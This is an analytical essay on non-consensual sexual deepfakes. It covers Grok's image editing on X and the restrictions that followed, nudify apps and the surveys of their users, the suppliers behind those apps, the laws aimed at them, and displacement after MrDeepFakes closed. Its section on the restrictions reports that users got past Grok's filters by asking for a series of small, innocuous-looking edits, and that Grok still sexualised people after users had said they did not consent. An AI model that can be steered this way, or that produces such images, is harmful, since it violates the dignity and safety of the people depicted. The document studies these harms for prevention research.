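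Musk's post advertised the feature and gave people an excuse of the kind that situational prevention tries to remove. The platform's owner treated the act as a joke in front of an enormous audience, in the same place where people decided whether to do it. But use was already growing and journalists soon spread the news too, so his post cannot explain the whole increase.

The audience on X added to the reward. People could perform for one another in public and watch others do the same, which Grok's private app did not offer. No data separate the effect of the audience from that of the convenience, because both came at the same time.

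When X limited the feature to subscribers, the number of images fell significantly, Conger and colleagues found. The price rose on its own date, but effort and risk rose with it because subscribers also have to leave billing details. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research organisation, argued in *Grok'd* that being able to trace users this way could be useful, since a banned user who has to pay again finds it harder to come back. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune that false details and temporary payment methods make such tracing easy to get round. The British government called the paywall "insulting" to victims. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said many of the accounts that had targeted her were already paying subscribers.

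### Offending in public

On X, each request appeared under the name of the account that made it, so *p*, the chance of being noticed, was close to 1. Opportunity theories would normally predict that a crime becomes rarer when offenders are this visible, but the inequality still favoured the act because *S*, the penalty for being noticed, was close to zero. Users saw thousands of others doing the same and very few facing consequences.

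CIR reports, without giving a percentage, that a few prolific posters accounted for a substantial part of the abuse, which fits this reading. Its analysts collected requests to Grok for one hour on 7 January and examined 1,625 of them, 1,168 about images of women and 457 about images of men. Nearly all of the requests about women were sexual. Many of those about men were meant to humiliate them, some with racial caricatures.

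Only six of the 20 most prolific offenders had joined X in 2025, although the analysts had expected the worst offenders to hide behind new accounts. The rest had held their accounts for at least a year. CIR found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20, in countries including the United States, India, Spain and Britain. Locations on X can be false, and one of the 16 seemed to be in Russia while claiming to be in America. The 20 may not be typical, because the analysts searched by keyword for only an hour, but these users do not seem to have been afraid of getting caught.

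### What the surge means for the claim that tools already existed

On 28 December, everyone on X could already use photo editors, nudify apps and open image models. If only access to a tool mattered, adding another should mainly have changed which one people used. Oh's comparison gives a rough upper limit on how much of the surge came from people switching tools. The five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. Even if that average is per site and all those images had moved to X, they would make up about 6% of Grok's 6,700 an hour.

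This is good evidence that most of the *public* images were additional, and that marginal risk depends on where a company puts a tool as well as on what the tool can do. It is weaker evidence about image abuse as a whole, because people use nudify apps in private and nobody knows how many of them switched to X for two weeks.

Someone who thinks AI adds little could also object that a fake bikini picture is much milder than the nudes other tools produce, and that most people who joined in wanted a quick joke and would soon have lost interest. These points have some force, and they make the total a poor guide to the amount of serious harm. But the pictures appeared in threads that the victims' friends and followers could read, and many victims told reporters they felt violated. The joke also depended on the tool, because hardly anyone would spend an evening in a photo editor on a joke that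 loses its point by the next day.

### After the restrictions

The share of such images in AI Forensics' figures fell from about half to under 10%, which would mean at least 80% fewer of them even if the total had stayed the same. The total also fell, so the real drop was larger. The second measurement dates from 13 and 14 January, so it was largely complete when X announced its block on editing real people. The paywall, some earlier unannounced filtering and the end of a craze are all more likely explanations for the fall than the announcement.

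Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still made sexual images of real people after the restrictions. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected 2 million public conversations with Grok, of which 51,477 contained an image it had made. They could still retrieve the images in 50,041 of these. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexual image of a real person and got one. A researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, which is 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images, or 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

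The 65% and 3% figures do not show that the share fell, because CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and a real person. Fontana and colleagues also had no data from before the restrictions, and they say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. Deleted pictures are a smaller problem for their estimate. Even if all 1,436 conversations they could not check had been abusive, the share would still be under 6%.

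About a quarter of the targets seemed to be private individuals, though the model that classified them was right only about half the time. (X had refused the researchers access to its data under EU rules, so they collected it through the public website.)

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Of these, 170 were responsible for more than one case each and together produced 56% of the total, and the nine most active produced 20%. This pattern would be expected if the restrictions deterred casual users but not persistent ones, as in Town B, but it could equally have existed before the restrictions. Banning the 170 repeat users would have prevented at most 56% of the cases, because the other 669 users produced one each.

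### Grok's own site and app

X's limits applied to Grok's account on X, but the chatbot's separate website and app stayed open. AI Forensics and Wired found that users could privately make far more explicit pictures there, including full nudity. According to CIR, the site required no login at the time and accepted a ticked box as proof of age. Apple and Google kept the app in their stores, although they had removed similar apps from other developers and 28 advocacy groups had asked them to act.

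Displacement should be large in this case because the substitute was close, better for the purpose and made by the same company. To measure the displacement, researchers would need to count images on Grok's site and app before and after 9 January, and only the company has those records.

General usage figures are a poor guide to what people did after X turned them away. Downloads of the Grok app peaked at more than 20 million in January and fell to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic data obtained by the Wall Street Journal and reported by Social Media Today. The monthly totals combine people whom X had turned away with people who had just heard of Grok in the news. The later fall does not show that people stopped using the app, since someone can install it once and use it for months. Fortune (2026) reports that the app's market share had reached a record 15.2% by early February,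 up from 1.6% a year earlier. Grok's share of web visits to chatbots rose from 2.4% in October to 3.5% in January, according to PPC Land. Both increases include homework and small talk as well as abuse, and both began before X restricted anything.

Some abuse with Grok continued. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's site, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still sexualised people after users had said that those people did not consent. These findings show that the abuse remained possible, but not how many people committed it. Nobody repeated Oh's count of the five other sites after 14 January to see whether they had gained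 users.

Displacement to the app would also change the harm. A private picture does not humiliate a woman in front of her followers unless the man who made it posts it, which is one of the steps X had removed. But she may never learn that the picture exists, and it may be much worse than anything Grok would have put on X.

### Defaults as guardians

From 29 December, X by default let any user have Grok alter any visible photograph and publish the result. The woman in the picture could make her account private, which is target hardening that she had to do herself, or complain afterwards. Many victims said X did not answer their reports. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still public on 15 January. CIR noticed people asking why a woman had posted a photograph of herself at all, even a wedding picture or a professional portrait.

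X was better placed than anyone else to act as a guardian, because it had the photograph, the written request, the account behind it and the finished picture before anything became public. In the pupil's case, different parties host the photograph, make the tool and run the group chat, and none of them sees the whole offence. More than half of the requests that CIR collected used similar or repeated wording, which a simple filter could have caught. Fontana and colleagues found that later requests often asked for a series of small edits that each looked harmless, so they recommend checking the whole conversation before releasing a picture.

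An image tool that refuses abusive requests by default can prevent harm without patrols or complaints. The company can also change the default for everyone overnight, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. CIR points out that abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image generator had been far less visible, and credits their basic safeguards. The comparison slightly overstates the safeguards' effect, because neither tool publishes its images directly to a social network.

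X does not seem to have thought of itself in this role. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. According to Vergnolle, X had published three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok, and one of which rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that a platform should not be free to leave an integrated service out of its risk assessment.

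### Investigations and lawsuits

By early December 2026 the European Commission had still not reached a decision in the formal investigation it opened early in the year. X was contesting a €120 million fine under the same law, with support from the US Justice Department. That fine predates the Grok affair and, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, concerned X's blue checkmarks. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first days of December. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was the best response while regulators had yet to enforce the existing rules.

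The British case had also moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography, and X had fixed the fault. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding that X broke the law. If it finds against X, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to have X blocked in Britain. CIR noted that the Online Safety Act seemed to cover Grok on X but not on its own site. X's restrictions had left the same gap.

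The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had taken over Grok, on 23 November over Grok's image tool. Both states allege that Musk's companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims. Since 1 August, Minnesota has banned apps and sites that let users make non-consensual sexual images, with fines of $500,000. xAI failed to block the law (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026).

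Women whom users had depicted in sexual situations brought a proposed class action against xAI in California. In July the judge let them remain anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). The judge later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In its filing for a stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports.

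xAI has meanwhile tried to place responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. It was the company's first case against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Suing users does raise *S* for anyone who hears about it. But the company made its own restrictions in January within days of the first government threats, and those changed what every user of the account could do, long before any court or regulator had reached a verdict.

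## Nudify apps, their users and their suppliers

The public craze for Grok's image editing lasted about two weeks, but nudify apps had let people do much the same thing in private for years. Ten of the leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. The count doesn't show whether millions of people tried a site once or far fewer kept coming back, who the visitors were, or what they would have done without the apps.

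### Who makes the images

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues asked 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States whether they had created, shared or threatened to share AI-made sexual images of someone without permission. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, 3.2% said they had, with rates of 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The overall rate is lower than the simple average of the three, about 4.1%, probably because the researchers weighted each country by population, which gives the low American rate the most influence.

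Men and younger adults were more likely to have taken part. People who made images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and people who shared them most often said it was for fun. But 22% of those who made images wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% wanted money. Among those who shared them, the figures were 26% and 20%.

Another 1.4% of respondents in the survey reported doing the same things with altered sexual images that did not involve AI, less than half the 3.2% who reported AI images. The questions covered their adult lives, and for most of that time they could have used a photo editor but not an easy AI tool. The difference is consistent with the apps having brought in people who would never have used a photo editor, but it does not prove this. Some of the 3.2% may only have passed on a picture that someone else made, and others might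 have used an editor if they had had nothing easier. Older respondents may also have forgotten what they did years ago.

An earlier survey makes the trend harder to judge. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites research published in 2022, before most of today's apps existed, in which about 8% of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain admitted making, sharing or threatening to share digitally altered sexual images. Umbach's lower figure of about 5% for altered images of every kind is poor evidence that the abuse has declined, because the two studies used different questions and different samples, and either difference could outweigh a real change.

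Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. In autumn 2025, 8% of them (11% of boys and 4% of girls) said they had made AI sexual content. The question also covered pictures of fictional characters and of the teenagers themselves, so if they all answered honestly, at most 8% had made abusive content. In Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*, one of the researchers suspects that teenagers underreported it because they may be reluctant to admit something that would alarm adults.

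The American child-safety nonprofit Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, and 2% admitted making deepfake nudes. Most of them had learned about the tools through app stores, search engines or social media, but this finding is based on only about 24 people.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research cited by Flynn and colleagues, published 2022 | 6,109 people in three countries | Making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images altered by any digital means | About 8% |
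| Umbach and colleagues, 2026 | 7,231 adults in three countries | The same acts, with AI | 3.2% |
| Common Sense Media, autumn 2025 | 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Making any AI sexual content | 8% |
| Thorn, 2025 | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 | Making deepfake nudes | 2% |

More than 80% of the young people in Thorn's survey recognised that deepfake nudes do harm, Education Week (2025) reports, but one in five of the teenagers thought it was legal to make one of someone else. Among the American teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 23% thought it less harmful than real pornography because nobody gets hurt. Adults are not much stricter. In a survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales, about a quarter accepted or felt neutral about making, sharing, viewing or selling non-consensual sexual deepfakes (Jacques, 2025, *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual,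 sexual deepfakes*). A pupil who wants to excuse making these images can therefore find many people who see little wrong with it.

### What offenders told interviewers

In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten people in Australia who had made and shared sexual deepfakes, and fifteen people who had been victims of them. A recruitment company found the participants by writing to people on its database. The offenders were eight men and two women aged 22 to 53, all willing to accept a small fee to discuss what they had done.

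Several participants remarked on how easy it had been to create the images. One had searched the web, found a site and put a picture in. Another was surprised by how simple it was and called that "quite scary". Participants often mentioned curiosity about the technology, particularly those over 35, who had grown up without such tools. One described a "little God like buzz" at being able to create the image.

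Curiosity was seldom the only motive, and it does not explain why all ten went on to share the pictures. Some wanted revenge on a former partner. After a relationship with one of his employees ended, one man sent altered pictures of her to workplace chat groups and to a group that included her adult daughter. Another put fake nudes of his former boyfriend on dating apps. He was angry but avoided pictures that could be traced to him, which supports Clarke's view that even angry offenders consider risk.

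Others wanted their friends' approval. One man made sexual pictures of male friends for stag parties and had some printed on T-shirts. Another said his friends were "in awe" of his skill. Four victims described extortion, a motive that none of the offenders admitted. Strangers they had met online threatened to send fake sexual images to their friends unless they paid.

Flynn and colleagues conclude that commercial tools, lax attitudes and the lack of punishment have given a broader range of people the means and the motive to offend. Their interviews are consistent with this, but seven of the ten offenders had also abused real intimate images, so for most of them the software added a method to an existing habit. It may still have widened their choice of victims, since it works on a photograph of anyone.

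Research on online communities also suggests that the range of victims is widening. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people on an anonymous message board. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of that gap must come from where the researchers looked, because the earlier studies covered dedicated sites and model libraries, where celebrities are the main attraction. Classmates and former partners were probably always more common on a board where users ask one another for pictures.

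Casual users of an app may have little in common with regulars on such a board. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who made sexual content with AI, many of them with computing backgrounds. They recruited only from communities that prohibit images of people who have not consented, but three participants admitted making such images anyway. Their reasons were sexual gratification, boredom, status in the community and pay. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found that members who write guides and answer questions played a part in 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. Newcomers who had already decided to make images would also ask for help, so these members may have recruited fewer people than the figure suggests.

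None of these researchers observed what users would have done without the tool. Surveys could provide better evidence by asking people whether they had ever faked a picture before, or what they did when an app failed. But people are bad at predicting their own behaviour, and offenders have a reason to emphasise how easy the act was. Flynn and colleagues noticed that some participants blamed the technology to avoid responsibility.

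The timing of the first school cases is better evidence that making an offence easier draws in new offenders. Indicator lists nine countries in which girls began to discover in 2023 that boys they knew had turned their photographs into nudes. That October, boys at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, used a nudify app on photographs of more than 30 girls. Boys had long wanted to impress their friends and embarrass girls, but by 2023 they needed only one photograph and an internet connection to make a nude. Journalists also began looking for such cases that year, which would make the rise seem steeper than it was.

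### Where the motive comes from

Feminist criminologists object that opportunity theorists take the motivated offender for granted. *G*, the offender's expected gain, is a given in the inequality. The theorists don't ask why a boy would value a picture of a humiliated girl, or why he would value it more if his friends see it.

Flynn and colleagues draw on male peer support theory, which Walter DeKeseredy proposed in 1988. It holds that some men have friends who encourage the abuse of women, give advice on it and make it feel normal. On this view, the members of the group chat are the pupil's audience and have also taught him what to admire. Döring and Le (2026) argue that any explanation has to start from gender. People already judge women's sexuality more harshly than men's, so a fake nude can ruin a woman's reputation in a way that has no equivalent for a man. Misogyny therefore affects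 several parts of the inequality. It raises the gain, lowers the informal cost because friends laugh when they might have objected, and increases the harm to the victim.

The survey of American teenagers supports part of this argument. Boys were nearly three times as likely as girls to have made AI sexual content, and access cannot explain that difference because both carry the same phones and can reach the same apps. Umbach's results fit the argument less well, because people who had shared sexual deepfakes more often reported sharing images of men (56%) than of women (41%). Flynn and colleagues' interviews may help explain this. The men they interviewed who had faked pictures of male friends mostly did it to mock them as gay, which also enforces ideas about manhood.

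Cultural criminologists, who study what crime means to the people who commit it, similarly object that opportunity theorists neglect thrill and defiance. They think a barrier can make an act more attractive. Mink and colleagues found something like this among people who make lawful sexual content, some of whom became interested after a general-purpose AI tool's refusal made them curious.

Kevin Steinmetz (2025) argues in *Routine Activities Theory* that routine activity theory is too vague to explain what causes victimisation. Its originators did not make clear which social changes matter, which daily activities they affect or how those activities lead to crime. Its main terms can also become circular. If a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate, one can always conclude that she was a suitable target and that no guardian was capable, since otherwise it would not have happened. Researchers can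 avoid this circularity by defining a suitable target as one the offender considers suitable, but then the theory is hard to distinguish from rational choice or deterrence. Steinmetz would keep the theory as a useful approach to describing crimes but stop treating it as a complete explanation.

Defenders of situational prevention can accept much of this. They need to know what will reduce an offence, which is a narrower question than why people want to commit it. Suicides fell when the gas supply in British homes became non-toxic, without anyone having to cure despair. The charge of circularity is also much weaker when someone names a measure in advance, because a prediction such as "if app stores and search engines drop these apps, people will make fewer fake nudes" could turn out to be false.

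The two sides expect different things from the same events.

| Event | What opportunity theorists expect | What critics who stress motive expect |
|---|---|---|
| The apps become hard to find, but attitudes stay the same | Far fewer fakes, and most casual users do nothing else instead | Fewer fakes, but more real images, threats and rumours about the same women |
| A school changes what boys admire, but the apps stay easy to find | Some improvement, mainly if friends start to object or report | Far fewer fakes, and less harassment of other kinds |
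| A tool starts to refuse requests | Most people give up | Some people take the refusal as a challenge |

To settle the question in the first row, researchers would have to count every kind of harassment the same people experienced before and after a measure against the apps. Surveys that covered only fake nudes would miss a man who went back to sharing real ones, as seven of the ten Australian offenders could have done. For now, opportunity theorists are probably thinking of curious users and jokers, while their critics are probably thinking of vengeful former partners.

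The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds. Flynn and colleagues base their explanation on masculinity and peer groups, and they recommend education about respect and consent. But they also want governments to regulate the availability of the tools, the search results that lead to them and the advertisements that promote them.

### The companies an app depends on

The map in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* sorts the technologies behind AI-made intimate images into 11 categories, which together fill five roles. Each role matches something that happened in the pupil's case or made it possible.

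| Role | Technologies | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, and the apps and sites that make a model easy to use | Turned the photograph into a nude |
| Distribution | Social networks, messaging services and other channels | Carried the picture to his classmates |
| Discovery | Communities of makers, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Led him to the app |
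| Infrastructure | Platforms that host code and models; hosting, domain and login services | Kept the app online and let him sign in |
| Money | Payment processors | Let the operator charge him |

Some of these roles are concentrated in a few companies. An Indicator audit of 85 nudify sites, which the map draws on, found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that Google's login service worked on 53. By comparison, 3.2% of the roughly 340 million adults in Australia, Britain and the United States is about 11 million people, more than any police force could investigate. None of the ten Australian offenders had faced a legal penalty, and the police took no action for the three victims who tried to report the abuse.

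A large supplier is much easier to hold to account. Regulators know where to find it, and outsiders can check from public records whether it still serves nudify sites, so its *p* in the inequality is close to 1. A change in its policy affects dozens of sites at once. It would also lose little income by dropping them. Indicator put the whole trade at a little over $36 million, which the operators depend on but which is negligible for Amazon.

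But a company that would lose little income by dropping a nudify app may overlook it unless a journalist or an official complains. Companies that sell advertising or take a share of app sales also earn a little from every nudify app they fail to catch. The operators want to make money, so if one host drops their site, they will look for another.

### Measures and their results

San Francisco's city attorney pursued the operators directly, and in June 2025 announced that the city had shut down ten sites that made sexual deepfakes. The ten leading sites that Indicator followed had 4% more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier, so the closures did not reduce traffic to the sites that remained. The figure may exaggerate the trade's growth, since a list of leading sites tends to leave out those that have just lost their visitors.

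Visits to one heavily publicised site had more than doubled, from under a million a month to 1.98 million. If that site was one of the ten, the other nine together lost about 7% of their visits. Many users may therefore have moved from one seller to another, as would happen in a market of close substitutes.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the company behind one network of nudify apps in the same month, but the advertising continued. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Meta's platforms from 10 September 2025 onwards, and more than 25,000 over the year. That is about 1,900 a month before 10 September and about 2,500 a month afterwards, even if the later count ran to the end of December. Indicator may have searched harder in the autumn, but there is no evidence in these counts that the lawsuit deterred advertisers. Meta could also refuse the advertisements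 itself, without going to court.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a person in a photograph. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, and they had earned $117 million, part of which went to Apple and Google. Apps that can undress people may also do other things, so these totals greatly overstate demand for fake nudes. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. The removals affected many sellers at once, so they are a better test of friction than closing a single site, but no count of new images or victims accompanied them. In April, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok as well.

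Search engines have been slower to act. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found that Google, Yahoo and Bing all returned at least one nudify tool among the first 20 results for three obvious search terms, and Bing listed one first every time. The institute examined 31 sites with a combined 21 million visits a month, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. It also counted 410,592 mentions of such tools on social media and other sites between June 2020 and July 2025. About 71% were on X, where many seemed to come from automated accounts. X could remove those without a new deepfake policy, since platforms generally ban fake accounts already.

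In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the main search engines to steer users away from nudify tools, and asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to cut off the sellers. Pressure from payment companies had helped to bring about Civitai's ban on models of real people, which Medeiros and colleagues consider evidence that a hosting service can act effectively. An operator who loses card payments can still ask for cryptocurrency, but a pupil who can only pay by card may give up.

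Payment companies can also harm people who make lawful content, including sex workers, when they act too broadly. Mink and colleagues distinguish targeted steps, such as withdrawing service from sites that host models for non-consensual images, from broad ones, such as removing all sexual content from online marketplaces. Digital-rights groups have objected to the broad steps. A payment company has little reason to check carefully which customers are lawful, because it loses less by dropping a lawful customer than by keeping an unlawful one.

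### Laws aimed at suppliers

Until recently, American legislators did not target most suppliers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* covers 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes in place by May 2026, and only five explicitly target companies or other suppliers of technology. The rest mostly punish people who make, request or share the images.

Tennessee prohibits tools designed to make such images, so its law can cover a nudify app that nobody has used yet. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider of an image generator that someone used to make them, if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. That rule should work better for general-purpose tools whose makers never intended abuse but did little to prevent it. A state with only one of these rules misses a large part of the problem.

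Minnesota's ban holds whoever owns or controls an app or site responsible if it nudifies pictures. The ban does not cover the AI model behind the app, so it does not apply to the developer of an open-weight model. An operator who builds a new app on the same model would be breaking the law again, but the law does not make the new app harder to build.

Britain has made it a crime to produce or distribute non-consensual sexual deepfakes, as Döring and Le note, and in December 2025 the government announced that it would also ban nudification tools. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, calls for such a ban in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The European Union's ban is too recent to have produced any results. Unlike San Francisco's lawsuits, a ban covers every seller, much as West Germany's rule on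 steering locks covered every car. However, a seller based abroad may ignore the ban, and regulators must then go back to asking hosts, app stores and payment companies to enforce it.

### Why single measures seem to fail

Many of these measures seem to have little effect, partly because pupils can come across nudify apps in several ways. If a pupil has an independent 50% chance of finding one through each of four routes (an advertisement, a search, an app shop and a social media post), his chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

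| Routes closed | Chance that he still comes across an app |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One | 88% |
| Two | 75% |
| Three | 50% |
| All four | 0% |

Closing the first route lowers his chance by only about 6 percentage points, while closing the last lowers it by 50. An evaluator who studied only the first measure would probably call it a failure, even though the later measures could not achieve much without it. The numbers are invented, and a real pupil could always hear about an app from a friend, but the pattern holds whenever one route can replace another. It supports the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's advice to act against discovery and demand as well as the distribution of images.

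The same calculation does not apply to people who already know where to go. On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, open-weight models produced most of the images and videos. Someone who runs a model on his own computer needs no app shop, advertisement or card payment. Medeiros and colleagues found that many members of such communities knew the law but were not worried about it, and that when services removed their files, they moved them to less restrictive ones. Apps that are shut down may also be getting easier to replace. The IWF warns that AI agents and "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and AI writes it, could make abusive sites easier than ever to build and maintain.

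## Closing forums, from MrDeepFakes to Kiwi Farms

A man who makes sexual deepfakes on his own computer may still want instructions, customers or an audience, and he can find all three on a forum. If the forum closes, he keeps his computer and skills, so whether he makes fewer fakes depends on how much he needed the other members and how easily he can find them again.

### How MrDeepFakes grew

MrDeepFakes, for years the largest open site for sexual deepfakes, came about because Reddit banned the first deepfake forum. Reddit removed that forum in February 2018, about two months after it opened. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) reports that MrDeepFakes opened as an independent site eight days later. Between January 2020 and August 2021, its members wrote about 725 forum posts a month, roughly 9.5% of the Reddit forum's total in its busiest month,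 January 2018.

The ban seems to have reduced public discussion for more than three years, even though a replacement site appeared almost at once. The comparison probably overstates the effect, since the busiest month coincided with a burst of press coverage and some of the interest would have faded anyway. The count also leaves out the videos on the new site. Timmerman and colleagues found another drawback in the posts. After repeated removals, members distrusted mainstream platforms, and many thought MrDeepFakes was the only place left where they could learn.

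Interest in deepfakes rose sharply from 2021. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that by November 2023 the site held about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of some 3,800 people, which had been viewed more than 1.5 billion times. Of its 1,880 uploaders, 657 had supplied over 95% of the videos. The forum had about 611,000 public profiles, so very few account holders had uploaded videos.

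Members could also commission videos. Han and colleagues found 830 paid requests from 707 buyers. More than 90% of the buyers made only one public request, perhaps because they dealt privately with the same seller afterwards. Most haggling was also private, but 58 posts mentioned a price, with an average of $87.50 and a range of $1 to $1,500. Moderators told buyers to distrust anything under about $50, and cheap automatic tools were already taking over the low-priced work.

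The researchers read 263 of the paid requests closely to see what buyers wanted. Nearly a quarter explicitly mentioned sexual pleasure. Some buyers wanted to humiliate the woman, including one who thought a fake might "humble her". In 7% of requests, the buyer presented the video as a gift that other members would also enjoy, and a few buyers praised the makers as artists. Buyers with these last two motives need an audience that shares their tastes, which is harder to replace than software.

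MrDeepFakes's moderators were poor guardians of anyone outside its membership. The site's rules allowed deepfakes only of celebrities who met minimum follower counts, but moderators hardly enforced them. Of the 1,942 most frequent targets, 271 (14%) fell far short of the requirements, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of them. One man asked for a video of someone he described as his partner, and later thanked the seller for finishing it within a week from a few photographs.

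### Three other sites after the closure

On 5 May 2025 a notice on MrDeepFakes announced that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently, that data loss had made it impossible to continue, and that the site would not relaunch (NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025)). A week earlier the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish real or fabricated intimate images of people without their consent. The provider may have withdrawn because of the vote, but nobody has confirmed this.

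Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as a single shock and looked for its effect on three other sites. These were the anonymous message board 4chan and two unnamed sites, which they call Website A and Website B. They counted weekly posts for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, 23 of them after the vote.

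To separate the effect of the shock from everything else that was changing on each site, the researchers built a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the shock. They blended sections of the same site that had no connection to deepfakes until the blend matched the deepfake section's posting before the vote.

In an invented example, a site's deepfake section gets 100 posts one week and 140 the next. Section X gets 80 and then 100, and section Y gets 120 and then 180, so half of X plus half of Y matches the deepfake section in both weeks. After a closure, X gets 90 posts and Y gets 150, so the same blend predicts 120 for the deepfake section. If that section gets 170, the estimated effect of the closure is 50 extra posts.

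To judge whether a gap like this could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the shock had hit it instead. They then ranked the sections by how far each had moved from its own blend. If 27 sections are ranked, one picked at random has a 1 in 27 chance of coming first, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.037.

| Site and section | Weekly posts above or below the estimate | Rank | p-value |
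|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

New contributors also increased, by about 111 a week on Website A and 11 a week in Website B's AI category. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concluded that the pressure had mainly moved activity to other sites and had not reduced it.

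### How far the study supports displacement

Website A is the most obvious place for members of MrDeepFakes to move. Like MrDeepFakes, it limits its deepfake section to people with some degree of fame, and as far as the researchers could tell, it ignores requests to remove material. But its posts began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed, so the closure can hardly explain the start of the rise. Users may have been reacting early to the American bill, or to Britain's Online Safety Act, which gave sites until 16 March to assess their risks.

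The researchers checked this by moving the start of the shock back to 16 March, and the average gap barely changed, from 737 to 763 extra posts a week. If the increase had begun with the House vote, adding six earlier weeks with no effect should have lowered the average to about 585 (737 × 23 ÷ 29). The check also changes the blend, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but it gives little support for a late April start.

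The 4chan result is hard to interpret because an incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, and it came back only three days before the vote. The requests board and its estimate both climbed back towards their old trend until about 19 May, so the first weeks of the gap may show only that some boards recovered faster than others. An eleven-day outage is unlikely to explain a gap that averaged more than 3,000 posts a week over five months, but it makes the start of the rise very hard to date. The p-value was 0.100, which is the lowest possible with only ten boards in the test but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

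In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts on that board, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates. Someone who had been watching videos of actresses on MrDeepFakes would not find much of a substitute there.

On Website B, the only category with a clear rise was "AI-generated", a recently introduced tag. It covers anything made with AI, including pictures of people who do not exist, and its use would probably have grown anyway as more users discovered it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that people may have changed how they labelled their posts, avoiding "Celebrities" or "Fakes". Posts in the category dipped slightly until mid-June and then rose steeply for a month, which is late for people looking for a new site in May.

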